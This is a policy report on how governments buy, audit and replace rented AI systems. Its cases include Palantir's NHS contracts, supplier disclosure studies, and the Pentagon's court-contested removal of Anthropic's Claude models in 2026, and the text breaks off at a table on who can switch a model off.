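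The Center for Procurement Advocacy proposes that agencies buy from a few platforms that each offer many models, instead of buying each model separately. This would make it easier to change models, and the group says agencies' data and workloads would remain portable. But agencies might become locked in to the platform instead. The group's members also include Amazon, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, which sell such platforms. GSA's own multi-supplier platform, USAi, might be a more neutral alternative, but it stopped being free in September 2026, according to *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026).

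### Palantir in the English health service

In March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, the National Health Service (NHS) in England hired Palantir for £1 to help combine data on hospital beds, staff and equipment. The work was urgent, and few people would have wanted to wait a year for a competition. That December, Palantir received a two-year contract worth about £23 million. In June 2023, NHS England gave it another contract, worth nearly £25 million, without competition, to keep existing services running and move them to a planned national system.

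That system, the Federated Data Platform, connects information held by hospitals and other NHS bodies, for example to help them schedule operations. NHS England did hold a competition for it, and in November 2023 chose a group led by Palantir for a contract worth up to £330 million over up to seven years.

Palantir won the largest of these contracts against other bidders. By then it had worked with NHS data for more than three years, and NHS staff already used its software. This must have helped, though it does not show that a rival would have won on equal terms. Palantir's experience may also have made its bid better. Suppliers often gain this kind of advantage from an early free or cheap contract, and they keep it even if the buyer follows every rule in the later competition.

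The contract has a break point after its first three years, in early 2027. The competition for the platform took about ten months, and installing it in hospitals has taken much longer. NHS England could use the break point to bargain for better terms, but it could not leave smoothly unless it had started preparing a replacement well before then.

### When one supplier is the better choice

Officials who choose a single supplier often have good reasons, and the evidence supports some of them better than others.

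The case for speed is strong in an emergency. The NHS needed a working data system within weeks in 2020, and US agencies needed better security quickly after SolarWinds. That argument is much weaker for a later contract, because officials have had time to hold a competition since the emergency purchase.

Buying in volume also lowers prices. Laura Stanton, who was GSA's acting head of purchasing, argued that agencies lose bargaining power when they negotiate separately and end up with different terms for the same product. OneGov supports her point, but it also shows that a government can buy as one customer from several suppliers, because GSA obtained low prices from competing AI developers. The Army obtained its discounts from one company for up to ten years, and if no rival is bidding for the same work, it will be harder to tell whether those prices remain good. Lawfare notes that the Pentagon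 has few ways to check whether a sole-source contractor's price is reasonable. One is to require certified cost data, but suppliers of commercial products are generally exempt.

The Open Contracting Partnership found that governments increasingly negotiate AI contracts centrally, which can be more efficient but leaves the decisions to fewer people. A mistake in one central agreement can affect every agency that uses it.

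A single supplier should also be easier to hold responsible, because it cannot blame another company when something fails. Microsoft made a related argument for G5, which it said would replace a "patchwork" of products and close the security gaps between them. But this helps little if the buyer cannot penalize the supplier. The Pentagon made one company responsible for keeping the F-35 flying, then paid it incentive fees while readiness mostly stagnated or fell. Relying on one company can also make its failures more damaging. In 2023, Chinese hackers read senior US officials' email, a breach that a federal review board blamed on a "cascade" of avoidable errors at Microsoft.

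The best argument for a single supplier is often the cost of integration. Products from one company are usually easier to connect, and an agency with few engineers may be unable to connect products from several. This argument justifies using one supplier for closely connected parts of a system, such as a database and the software that controls access to it. It is weaker for a general chatbot, or for an AI model that a platform can replace with another. Integration costs most at the beginning, so an agency that cites it at every renewal should be able to show what a move would cost now.

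## Can a government inspect an AI system it rents?

An agency that relies on a single supplier often also relies on it for information, including how well the system works. The agency can usually test the system's answers, but it seldom sees the data and the model behind them, and suppliers often refuse to show more. Official auditors have also found agencies that made little use of the access they had.

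### Five kinds of access

| Access | What auditors can find out | What they still cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | What the system is for, its known limits and the tests the supplier reports | Whether the supplier's account is accurate |
| Queries | How the current version handles cases the auditors choose | How it handles cases they did not think of, and why |
| Logs and version history | What the system did in real cases, and which version did it | Why it did so, and anything nobody recorded |
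| Training and test data | What the model learned from, and whether the supplier's tests resemble the agency's work | How the model uses what it learned |
| Weights | How the exact model behaves under any test, including tests of its internal workings | The filters and instructions around the model, and often a plain reason for an answer |

In the invented example of the unemployment office, the AI service wrongly turned down people with irregular working hours. Documents might show that the supplier had left people without steady wages out of its tests, but only if the supplier chose to mention it.

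With little more than an ordinary login to the service, the auditors can submit pairs of claims that differ only in the hours worked and compare the recommendations. A difference would be strong evidence of a fault, but a clean result is weaker evidence that the service is safe. If auditors test 300 randomly chosen past claims and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. (Dividing three by the number of error-free tests gives roughly the upper end of a 95% confidence range.) At 10,000 claims a week, a 1% error rate would mean 100 wrong recommendations.

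Logs would let the auditors find the people the service had already turned down. Training data can help explain a fault and sometimes predict one. FEMA officials told GAO that they expected their damage-assessment model to make more mistakes on images from regions missing from its training data, so they knew where to check for errors. The supplier's test data also matter, because an accuracy of 95% means little to the unemployment office if the test cases included nobody with irregular hours.

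Auditors who have the weights can run the same model on their own machines and repeat any test. They can also look inside it for patterns associated with a fault, though this takes rare skills and the methods are imperfect. The weights do not include the filters, standing instructions and search tools the supplier has added, so a test of the weights alone may not match what staff see. Access to the weights also doesn't guarantee other kinds of access. For example, anyone can download an open-weight model, but its developer may never have published the training data.

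An audit also goes out of date. Suppose auditors test the service on 3 March, the supplier moves it to a new model under the same product name on 20 March, and the auditors deliver a reassuring report on 31 March. The report describes a system that nobody uses any more. The new model may be better overall and still worse for some claimants, as Xu and Wu found with successive OpenAI models. A supplier can also change the results without changing the model. Washington Technology points out that OpenAI's Pentagon agreement lets the company update, on its own initiative, the classifiers that monitor use.

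An agency could catch many unannounced changes to a model by running the same few hundred cases through it every night. Each case should be run several times, because the model's answers vary even when the model hasn't changed. These tests would show that something had changed but not what, and they would miss changes that affect only other kinds of cases.

### What suppliers disclose

Documents are the easiest kind of access for suppliers to grant, but even these tend to lack detail. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 US public bodies, asks AI suppliers to complete a FactSheet of 23 open questions. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues scored 39 completed FactSheets on a three-point scale and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies.

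Suppliers were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 received full marks for this. Twenty-two received the lowest mark on training data. One supplier wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one gave no performance results, though 18 of those named a measure such as accuracy. None of the suppliers that reported results had used a public dataset, so an agency could not compare one product's "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" with a rival's figure.

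It is hard to say how typical these suppliers are. They completed the form, so they may be more open than most, although some had to complete it to join the coalition. They may also tell customers more in private than they write in a form that competitors can read. A city privacy specialist said that one supplier gave imperfect but useful answers because it "felt safe in the relationship".

Asking suppliers directly for information often fails too. Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024 for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024). Suppliers frequently cited intellectual property when they refused to answer questions. They withheld weights, training data and accuracy figures for different demographic groups, and in some cases would not say whether they would train their models on the city's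 data. Cities generally had to sign a contract before they could try a paywalled system, and they often did not renegotiate when problems appeared later.

Some suppliers were more helpful. One explained where its autonomous drones were inaccurate, and the city wrote its rules to avoid using them there. Cities could also do more if their reviewers had the power to refuse a purchase. When a supplier told one IT director that basic performance information was "proprietary", she could turn the product down because her city required an AI review before any purchase. In other cities, reviewers could only object, and many purchases went ahead anyway.

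The researchers found these cities through their own contacts. Large cities are over-represented and no suppliers took part, so the study is a better guide to the kinds of refusal that occur than to how often they occur. Cities also cannot audit AI features they don't know about, and Johnson, Silva and Heidari say in a later article, *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (2025), that suppliers increasingly introduce such features under existing contracts without notifying city staff.

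### Working from the outputs alone

An agency that cannot see inside a model can still try to correct its outputs. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested this approach for early warning systems, which colleges usually buy from outside suppliers to predict which students will not finish their courses. They had 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario but could not experiment on the college's live system, so they trained a similar model. They then tried six methods of adjusting its predictions without inspecting or retraining it.

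Before any correction, the model predicted that 91.6% of international students and 75.6% of domestic students would succeed. A prediction of success can harm a student, because advisers contact only students flagged as at risk. One correction method widened the gap, to 92.1% and 71.3%. Another increased the share of struggling international students whom the model missed, from 56% to 77%. Both methods treated international students as the disadvantaged group because there were fewer of them. A third method brought the groups' rates closer together but flagged roughly half of all students, far more than the 8–25% whom advisers could realistically help.

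The researchers call this "fairness theatre" because the figures on a college's dashboard converge while the errors students experience stay the same or get worse. They partly blame contracts that deny colleges access to the model.

The study is stronger evidence against quick corrections than for access to the model. The two misdirected methods failed because of how the researchers defined disadvantage. When they defined it by the measured gap between groups instead of by group size, one of the methods narrowed the gap. They discovered the mistake from predictions and student outcomes, which a college would also have. They did not test what a college could achieve if it could retrain the model. Full access would not have removed every conflict, because when groups succeed at different rates, no method can satisfy all the common definitions of fairness at once.

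### Trade secrets and commercial terms

In the 2010s, Houston's school district rated its teachers with a system it could not check. A statistical model from the software company SAS estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test scores, and the district used the ratings in decisions about dismissals. SAS treated its equations and source code as trade secrets, and the district did not verify the scores itself. Teachers and their union sued.

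In May 2017, a federal court ruled that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The judge wrote that if a secret algorithm made fair dismissals impossible, the remedy was to overturn the district's policy and leave the trade secrets intact, and he did not order SAS to publish anything. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that nobody could verify.

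Because the case was settled, no court reached a final judgment on the claim. But the ruling suggests that a government may have to stop using a system it cannot explain, even if the supplier has done nothing unlawful. The ruling protected people who stood to lose their jobs but gave the school district no right to inspect the model.

A US agency that rents an AI system normally has to get the right to inspect it from its contract. Most federal AI purchases follow Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the commercial route that starts from the supplier's standard terms. In *FAR from the APA*, published in the Yale Journal on Regulation, James Goodwin and Arvind Salem argue that Part 12 is ill-suited to making suppliers disclose weights, training data or audit logs. Their example is SweetREX, a tool that runs mainly on Google's Gemini. The Department of Government Efficiency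 used it to review more than a thousand sections of the US housing department's regulations, and staff who disagreed with the tool had to justify their disagreement in writing. The law requires agencies to give reasons for changing a rule and forbids them to rely on improper factors. Goodwin and Salem say that an agency cannot show it has complied if it doesn't know how the model learned. They want agencies to buy AI for such decisions under Part 15, the slower, fully negotiated route.

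Part 12 is probably less of a barrier than this suggests. *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (Tillipman, 2026) explains that officials can seek a waiver to add unusual terms and can insist on broader rights in commercial software than the standard licence gives. Under Part 15, officials could ask for more, but the supplier could refuse, and Google would be unlikely to hand over Gemini's training data for one department's project. Even if it did, the data would not show whether a particular prejudice had affected a particular recommendation. The department would learn more by giving the tool carefully chosen regulations and examining what it recommended.

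In her 2026 article *Buying Blind*, Jessica Tillipman argues that the government's preferred ways of buying AI lead it to accept too little oversight. She writes in a summary for Washington Technology that commercial buying makes it hard for suppliers to enforce limits on use, and equally hard for the government to obtain transparency, audit rights and protection against lock-in. GW TAI (2026), which publicised an interview with her at George Washington University, lists reduced testing and documentation among the practices that worry her. These practices make already opaque systems even harder to examine.

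This is a legal argument and does not measure how many federal contracts lack audit rights. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) provides some evidence from the states. It analyses thousands of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and reports that such contracts overwhelmingly lack provisions for transparency, fairness and accountability.

An agency's audit rights may also extend only to the integrator. If the agency reaches Claude only through Palantir's platform, for example, it may be able to inspect only what Palantir holds. In March 2026, GSA proposed a clause that would make the contractor responsible for every AI provider behind it, though the clause would not by itself let anyone examine the model. Tillipman gives the example of a small company that sells a document-analysis tool built on Claude. The company would have to ensure that Anthropic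 complied, even though it might have only an ordinary commercial agreement with Anthropic and no practical way to check. If it wrongly certified that Anthropic had complied, it could owe triple damages under the False Claims Act.

### Why suppliers limit access

Suppliers told Kuehnert and colleagues that they feared losing trade secrets to competitors through public records requests. One said "everything's FOIAed", referring to the US Freedom of Information Act. Another would not disclose its methods because "that's our edge". The fear is reasonable, especially for a small company whose main asset may be its prompts and some fine-tuning. Federal law exempts trade secrets from disclosure, but a firm without specialist lawyers may not want to rely on the exemption, and state laws differ.

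One solution is to let auditors inspect sensitive material in confidence, on the supplier's premises if necessary. The argument for secrecy is also much weaker for results than for methods. If a supplier tells a city how accurate its product is for older and younger residents, or whether it will train its models on the city's data, a competitor learns little about how to copy the product.

Many suppliers cannot answer even if they want to. A company that builds on another developer's model often has no information about the model's training data or internal workings. Some interviewees suggested that the FactSheet offer a list of common models to choose from, since "everyone is using GPT". This would save time, but the agency would still have to get the missing information from the developer.

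Developers of the most capable models have a further reason to protect their weights, because a thief could run a stolen copy without the original safeguards. This is a good reason not to give every customer a copy, and most agencies would have little use for one anyway. They could answer most of their questions by querying the model, reviewing logs and being told about changes, at much less risk to the developer.

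Suppliers also complain of unequal treatment. In *Disclosure for thee but not for me*, Timm objects that GSA's revised clause, issued in June 2026, would impose costly disclosure rules on contractors while agencies fail to disclose their own use of AI. Timm is a lawyer who represents contractors, but the complaint has some basis. The first draft of the clause let the government test suppliers' systems without revealing its own data or methods. The government has a good reason for some secrecy, because a supplier that knows the test questions can tune its product to them. Federal guidance tells agencies to keep their test data from suppliers. Tillipman proposes that agencies publish the test criteria and give suppliers a chance to fix any problems found. An agency could do this and still keep the questions secret.

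### Agencies that do not look

Access is of little use to an agency that has nobody who can interpret what it finds. In the US city interviews, a privacy specialist told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked suppliers for a standard statistical measure of fit but did not know what value would be good enough.

Federal agencies have similar problems, and GAO's 2026 review describes purchases affected by the shortage of technical experts. At Veterans Affairs, officials buying a system to assess benefit claims struggled to decide how to judge the bids. At the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a shortage of data scientists and security experts delayed work on a system for detecting intrusions. The problem may be getting worse. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on the Pentagon's AI strategy, warns that retirements, buyouts and job cuts are depleting the government's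 acquisition workforce.

After awarding the contract, FEMA could not make the supplier of its disaster-planning tool test it. The agency might have been able to run its own tests, but it would have needed experts who are hard to find. It had retired the tool by February 2026. Agencies also have no standard test to use. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist because the systems vary so much.

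Some public bodies can evaluate AI systems well from their outputs alone. GSA repeatedly runs the same tests on leading models for its USAi platform, partly to decide whether new versions are worth their often much higher prices. One city wanted to know whether its gunshot-detection system still worked. The supplier provided neither results nor advice on how to measure them, so city staff devised their own measures.

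The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had much better access to VA GPT, a general chat tool it created itself, and still did not monitor it properly. The department also gives staff Microsoft's Copilot Chat, another general chat tool, and they may use both with patient information. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined a sample of 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another and found that 79 were for clinical work, mostly for drafting notes about patients.

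The department already had safeguards for a similar product, an AI scribe that listens to appointments and drafts medical notes. It classed the scribe as "high-impact", which meant testing it before use and monitoring it afterwards. It did not class either chat tool this way, although staff used them for much the same purpose. Its AI leaders compared the chat tools to a search engine. The inspectors called this comparison flawed because, instead of finding existing pages, a chat tool writes new text that may end up in a patient's record.

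VA also had no way to identify which records staff had written with AI. If inspectors later discovered that one version of VA GPT tended to omit allergies, for example, they could not find the affected patients by searching for notes the tool had drafted. The inspectors searched a safety reporting system that receives about 180,000 reports a year and found no mention of AI. Harm from the tools could still have gone unrecorded, because the system had no category for AI and staff who reported an error might not have known that a chatbot had contributed to it.

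The department could not blame a supplier for withholding the tool, at least in the case of VA GPT. One AI leader said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The department accepted the inspectors' recommendations, one of them only in principle, and aims to carry them out by April 2027.

VA does not seem unusual. Timm counted more than 50 uses of generative and similar AI in civilian agencies' purchasing and administration, only one of which an agency had labelled high-impact. Some of the others may not be high-impact, since a tool that drafts routine paperwork is less risky than one that scores bids. But agencies choose the labels themselves, and they have less work to do when they don't label a use high-impact.

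### Inspection by outsiders

Other bodies can sometimes examine a model that an agency cannot. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test leading models, sometimes before release, under voluntary agreements with developers. They have experts whom a city or a benefits office could not hire. But they focus on dangers such as help with cyberattacks or weapons, and are unlikely to notice if a model misreads claims from people with irregular working hours. GAO reports that the US centre also intends to develop test methods that others can use. These may help agencies more than its tests of individual models.

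The European Union has gone further by giving regulators legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer, evaluate the model and request access to the source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

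The Act also lets national regulators examine the training data of high-risk systems and, as a last resort, their source code. High-risk systems include many used to decide on public benefits. The duties regulators would be checking were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

An agency that only rents a system cannot use these powers itself, but it may benefit indirectly. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on those models information about their capabilities and limits, so an integrator in Europe should be able to answer some of the questions that American suppliers left blank on their FactSheets.

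## Can a government replace an AI supplier it depends on?

A government may want to replace an AI supplier because an inspection has found faults, a rival is cheaper or the two sides have fallen out. The fullest test of such a replacement so far followed a falling-out between the US government and Anthropic. In February 2026 the government ordered the Pentagon to remove Anthropic's Claude models from its systems, including classified networks where no other leading model was available. The removal took about seven months, roughly a month longer than the order allowed.

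### Four contracts, one model in use

Under the agreements of July 2025, each worth up to $200 million, the Defense Department (which the current administration calls the Department of War) had four suppliers of advanced AI: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But only Anthropic's models were running on the department's classified networks.

Anthropic had a long head start over any rival starting from scratch, however good the rival's model was. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), one of two court rulings on the dispute, records that US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the department also used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic had obtained a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting.

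Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later called this arrangement a mistake. He told reporters in September 2026 that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" and would have been badly placed if that model had fallen behind its competitors (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### The "any lawful use" memo

The dispute began over unclassified work in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the department discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its limits on how the military could use Claude and to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Under such a clause, a supplier cannot forbid any use that the law allows. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy in an AI strategy memo that required "any lawful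 use" language in every department contract for AI services.

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits but insisted on keeping its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its policy for the department's work already permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued in emails to Michael that Claude could not yet be trusted to fight autonomously, given how grave a mistake could be. He also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

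The department believed that the law, not a supplier's terms of service, should limit what the military does. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Michael had the more practical worry that Claude might not be available when commanders needed it. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either prohibition. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that press accounts in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use.

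Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a court brief supporting the department, put its case more moderately than Hegseth did. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to the uncertainty that arises when the military depends on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

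Each side had a reasonable concern that favoured ending the relationship. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had many other suppliers. He gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a legal label that lets the department bar a company's products from sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without its limits.

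One of these threats treated Anthropic as a danger and the other as indispensable. A federal judge later cited the contradiction as evidence that the department did not really fear sabotage. The threats are easier to reconcile if the department wanted to stop using Anthropic but still needed it. Hegseth was right that he had other suppliers, but their models were not running on the networks where the military used Claude.

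### From the order to the last use

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses the "all lawful uses" clause |
| 27 February | President Trump orders all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and similar users; Hegseth announces the supply chain designation |
| 3 March | Hegseth signs the formal designation, under two separate laws |
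| 5 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 26 March | A California court suspends Trump's order and the designation under the first law |
| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refuses to suspend the designation under the second law |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic; six months have passed since Trump's order |
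| 10 September | Michael says "about 90%" of the work has moved |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit rules for the Pentagon |
| Early October | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's tools |

The department was still negotiating with Anthropic on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, when Michael sent the company new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". The government also needed Anthropic's help to stop using its products. Hegseth's announcement said the company would keep serving the department for up to six months. Trump threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not cooperate, although Amodei had already offered to help.

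Civilian agencies moved much faster, according to the Northern District of California. On 27 February GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March, and Treasury staff had lost access by the end of that week. These agencies probably had less to disconnect than the Pentagon did. They also show how easily a government can confuse ceasing to use a supplier with replacing it. On 2 March HHS told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", but by October it was using Claude again.

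The Pentagon had to replace the Claude models it removed. Before it approved each new version of Claude, the department and its cloud suppliers tested the model's security, gave it prompts resembling real work, and compared its answers with those of people and with a baseline. Replacements presumably went through similar tests. By September, military users had tried newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on Palantir's Maven platform.

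Trump's six months ended on 27 August, and the 180 days in the removal order ended on about 1 September. The department missed its own deadline by about a month. Some of the delay may have been deliberate or at least tolerated, because the California injunction had suspended part of the removal's legal basis. But the injunction left the department free to change suppliers by ordinary means, and Michael still aimed to finish by the end of September.

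### Where the record conflicts

Officials and journalists disagree about Maven, probably the most important system involved. Michael said on 10 September that all the Maven and other Palantir work had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources said in October that Claude had been in use in Maven the week before. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), which carried the BBC's report, describes Maven as the system through which the department had used Claude to analyse intelligence.

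Both accounts could be true. The department might have made other models the default on Maven in the spring and let some users keep choosing Claude, or Michael might have meant that replacements were ready for everyone who needed one. But if Claude was still being used for important work on Maven in late September, his statement was misleading. He also had an interest in making the move sound easy. The department could settle the question by publishing Maven's logs, which should record which model answered each request, but it has not done so.

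Michael's figure of "about 90%" is also hard to interpret because he did not say what he was counting. Suppose a department uses a model in ten systems, and one handles 80% of requests. If the department moves the other nine, it has moved 90% of its systems but only 20% of its requests.

It is also unclear whether the Pentagon stopped using all of Anthropic's products. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model offered for defensive cybersecurity. News reports in the California court record said the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy it. The public statements about the end of the migration concern the work Claude had been doing and do not say whether Mythos was still in use.

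Accounts of the contracts also differ. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary of the Washington case, says the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation. Months later, government lawyers told the California court that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. The injunction may explain the difference, since it restored the situation as it was before 27 February.

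### What it cost to replace Claude

Reuters reported in March 2026 that new security approvals could take 12 to 18 months, but the department moved off Claude in about seven. This suggests that approvals can come faster when the President and the defence secretary insist. It may also have helped that the department used Claude largely through platforms. A source close to Palantir had said that changing the models on its platform was simple. But the two periods may not be comparable, because the department may have dropped some uses of Claude without replacing them, and those would have needed no new approval.

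Reuters reported that staff were doing by hand some of the work Claude used to do. Nobody has published an estimate of how many hours this took or whether the results were worse.

Contractors also had to change their products. Trade associations told the California court that their members had faced terminated contracts and disrupted work, and that some had to re-engineer what they sold to the government. The associations supported Anthropic in the case and gave no overall figure. One Anthropic partner, which had been spending millions of dollars a year with the company, switched to a competitor's model to serve the Food and Drug Administration. When an agency uses AI through another company's product, that company may do most of the work of switching, but it can try to recover the expense in its next contract.

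The difficulty of replacing Claude depended partly on how much the government wanted contractors to remove. Hegseth's announcement barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic. In court, the Justice Department described a much narrower ban. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that, under the first law, contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department. They could also use it, under a general licence, to write software for a military system. Removing Claude from a system is manageable, but finding and rewriting all the code it had helped produce would have been far harder.

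Users disagree about the replacements. Michael said that people working on Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. He did not say which version of Claude they were comparing, and by September it may have been an old one. Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which could not work inside an email inbox or connect to other programs, so this is not a fair comparison of the models. The official also complained that they could not build agents there, although the platform's training team had been teaching sailors in Hawaii to build them that July. Both accounts are anecdotal, and a proper comparison would test the old and new models on the same military tasks. If the department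 has done this, it has not released the results.

The public record also does not show how much the department spent, how many systems it changed or which model replaced Claude in each. Without this information, other governments cannot use the case to budget for a similar move.

### What the courts said about the right to stop buying

Neither court questioned the Pentagon's right to buy AI from another supplier. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Her preliminary injunction in March did not require the department to use Claude or prevent it from switching suppliers. Her final ruling in August left it free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

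Lin objected that the government had gone further by banning Anthropic from all federal work and telling military contractors to cut every tie with it. She found that officials were punishing the company for criticising them in public, which violated its right to free speech. The designation also failed under the first law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. In her view, a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on its contract terms.

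An agency's reasons can therefore matter even when it is entitled to change supplier. Several agencies argued that they had merely chosen among optional AI models as part of routine IT management. Lin ruled that eight civilian agencies had acted unlawfully because they were carrying out Trump's order when they stopped using Claude. Five others, including HHS and Veterans Affairs, won on this point because the record did not show that their decisions were final. An agency that had compared suppliers and recorded its own reasons for leaving would have had a much stronger case.

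The D.C. Circuit considered the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which defines risk more broadly. Its definition covers "any person" who may manipulate a product to deny or disrupt its use, and does not mention adversaries. The court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for the company's views on regulation. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought the department could reasonably worry that a model with too many built-in limits would shut down during an operation.

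The second law is particularly useful to a government that gets its AI through integrators. Ending an agency's own contract with a model's developer does not remove the model from products the agency buys from other companies. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with this, and pointed to one that stops contractors from giving subcontracts above $45,000 to companies barred from government work. But that rule exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, which might include many AI services. The second law lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier from subcontracts directly. The D.C. Circuit also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without the delay and expense of examining each contractor's uses of Claude.

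The courts also disagreed about whether the department could act before hearing from Anthropic. Lin held that the company should have had a chance to respond before the designation, because the department had shown no real urgency. The D.C. Circuit held that the need to move quickly justified hearing the company afterwards. In April, when it refused to suspend the designation, the D.C. Circuit had said it was reluctant to manage "how, and through whom, the Department of War secures vital AI technology" during a war.

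Judge Karen Henderson dissented in September. She thought the second law was aimed at deception and sabotage, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. CCIA, a technology industry association that had supported Anthropic in court, similarly argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority's reading could turn ordinary licence terms into a security risk. If suppliers respond by staying out of defence work, the Pentagon will have fewer alternatives the next time it wants to drop a supplier. That has not happened so far. OpenAI announced its agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic.

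The law is not settled. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision lets the Pentagon punish companies for refusing its demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case. A reversal would limit the government's power to exclude a supplier from other companies' products, but would probably not affect its right to stop buying from that supplier, which Anthropic did not dispute.

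### Would it work for a smaller buyer?

The Pentagon replaced a model and kept the platform around it. Maven still belongs to Palantir, and the department was making Maven a permanent budget item while removing Claude. This supports the view that the model is one of the easier layers to replace. It offers little evidence on whether the Pentagon could leave Palantir, or whether the Navy could leave Microsoft's cloud in less than the 36 months it estimated.

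The Pentagon had unusual advantages in replacing a model. It already had agreements with three of Anthropic's rivals, so it did not need to hold a competition first. It was also a large enough customer to get versions of their models adapted for military use. Its leaders treated the move as urgent and accepted that staff would lose a tool many of them liked. It could keep using Claude while it tested the alternatives because Anthropic cooperated and, on the evidence before the California court, could not disable the copies already installed. A government that rents a model hosted on the supplier's own servers might have much less time to switch.

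A small agency inside a large government can share some of these advantages. When GSA suspended Claude on USAi, the agencies on that platform still had other companies' models, which somebody else had already bought and connected. For general work such as drafting and summarising, a small agency might change models faster than the Pentagon did. It would have much more trouble replacing a system built around its own records. The invented unemployment office, which had no second supplier and no fallback, needed 40 weeks to replace its claims service, compared with about 31 weeks for the Pentagon, which already had rival suppliers under contract.

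A small country may be in the same position as that office. England's health service took about ten months to hold a competition for its data platform. If a government needed that long to choose a new AI supplier and then seven months to move, it would depend on its old supplier for nearly a year and a half. This estimate is rough because the health service was buying something much larger than a model, and a small country would have fewer systems to change. But a small country would also have fewer engineers, and suppliers would have less reason to adapt a product for it or put its request first.

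The United States could threaten to compel Anthropic to keep supplying Claude because Anthropic is an American company. Most other governments could not do this to an American supplier and would have to rely on their contracts and the company's goodwill. Changing supplier might not reduce that dependence much, because all four companies that the Pentagon signed up in 2025 are American. A foreign government that moved from one to another would still rely on a company that Washington can pressure, as it did Anthropic.

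## Who can actually switch the system off?

A government is rarely the only party that can stop an AI system it rents. The developer, the company that runs the machines, or the government of the country where either company is based may also be able to stop it. Who can do so depends largely on where the model runs.

### Four ways to run a model

| Way of running the model | Who can stop it | Who can change it | What fails slowly if updates end |
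|---|---|---|---|
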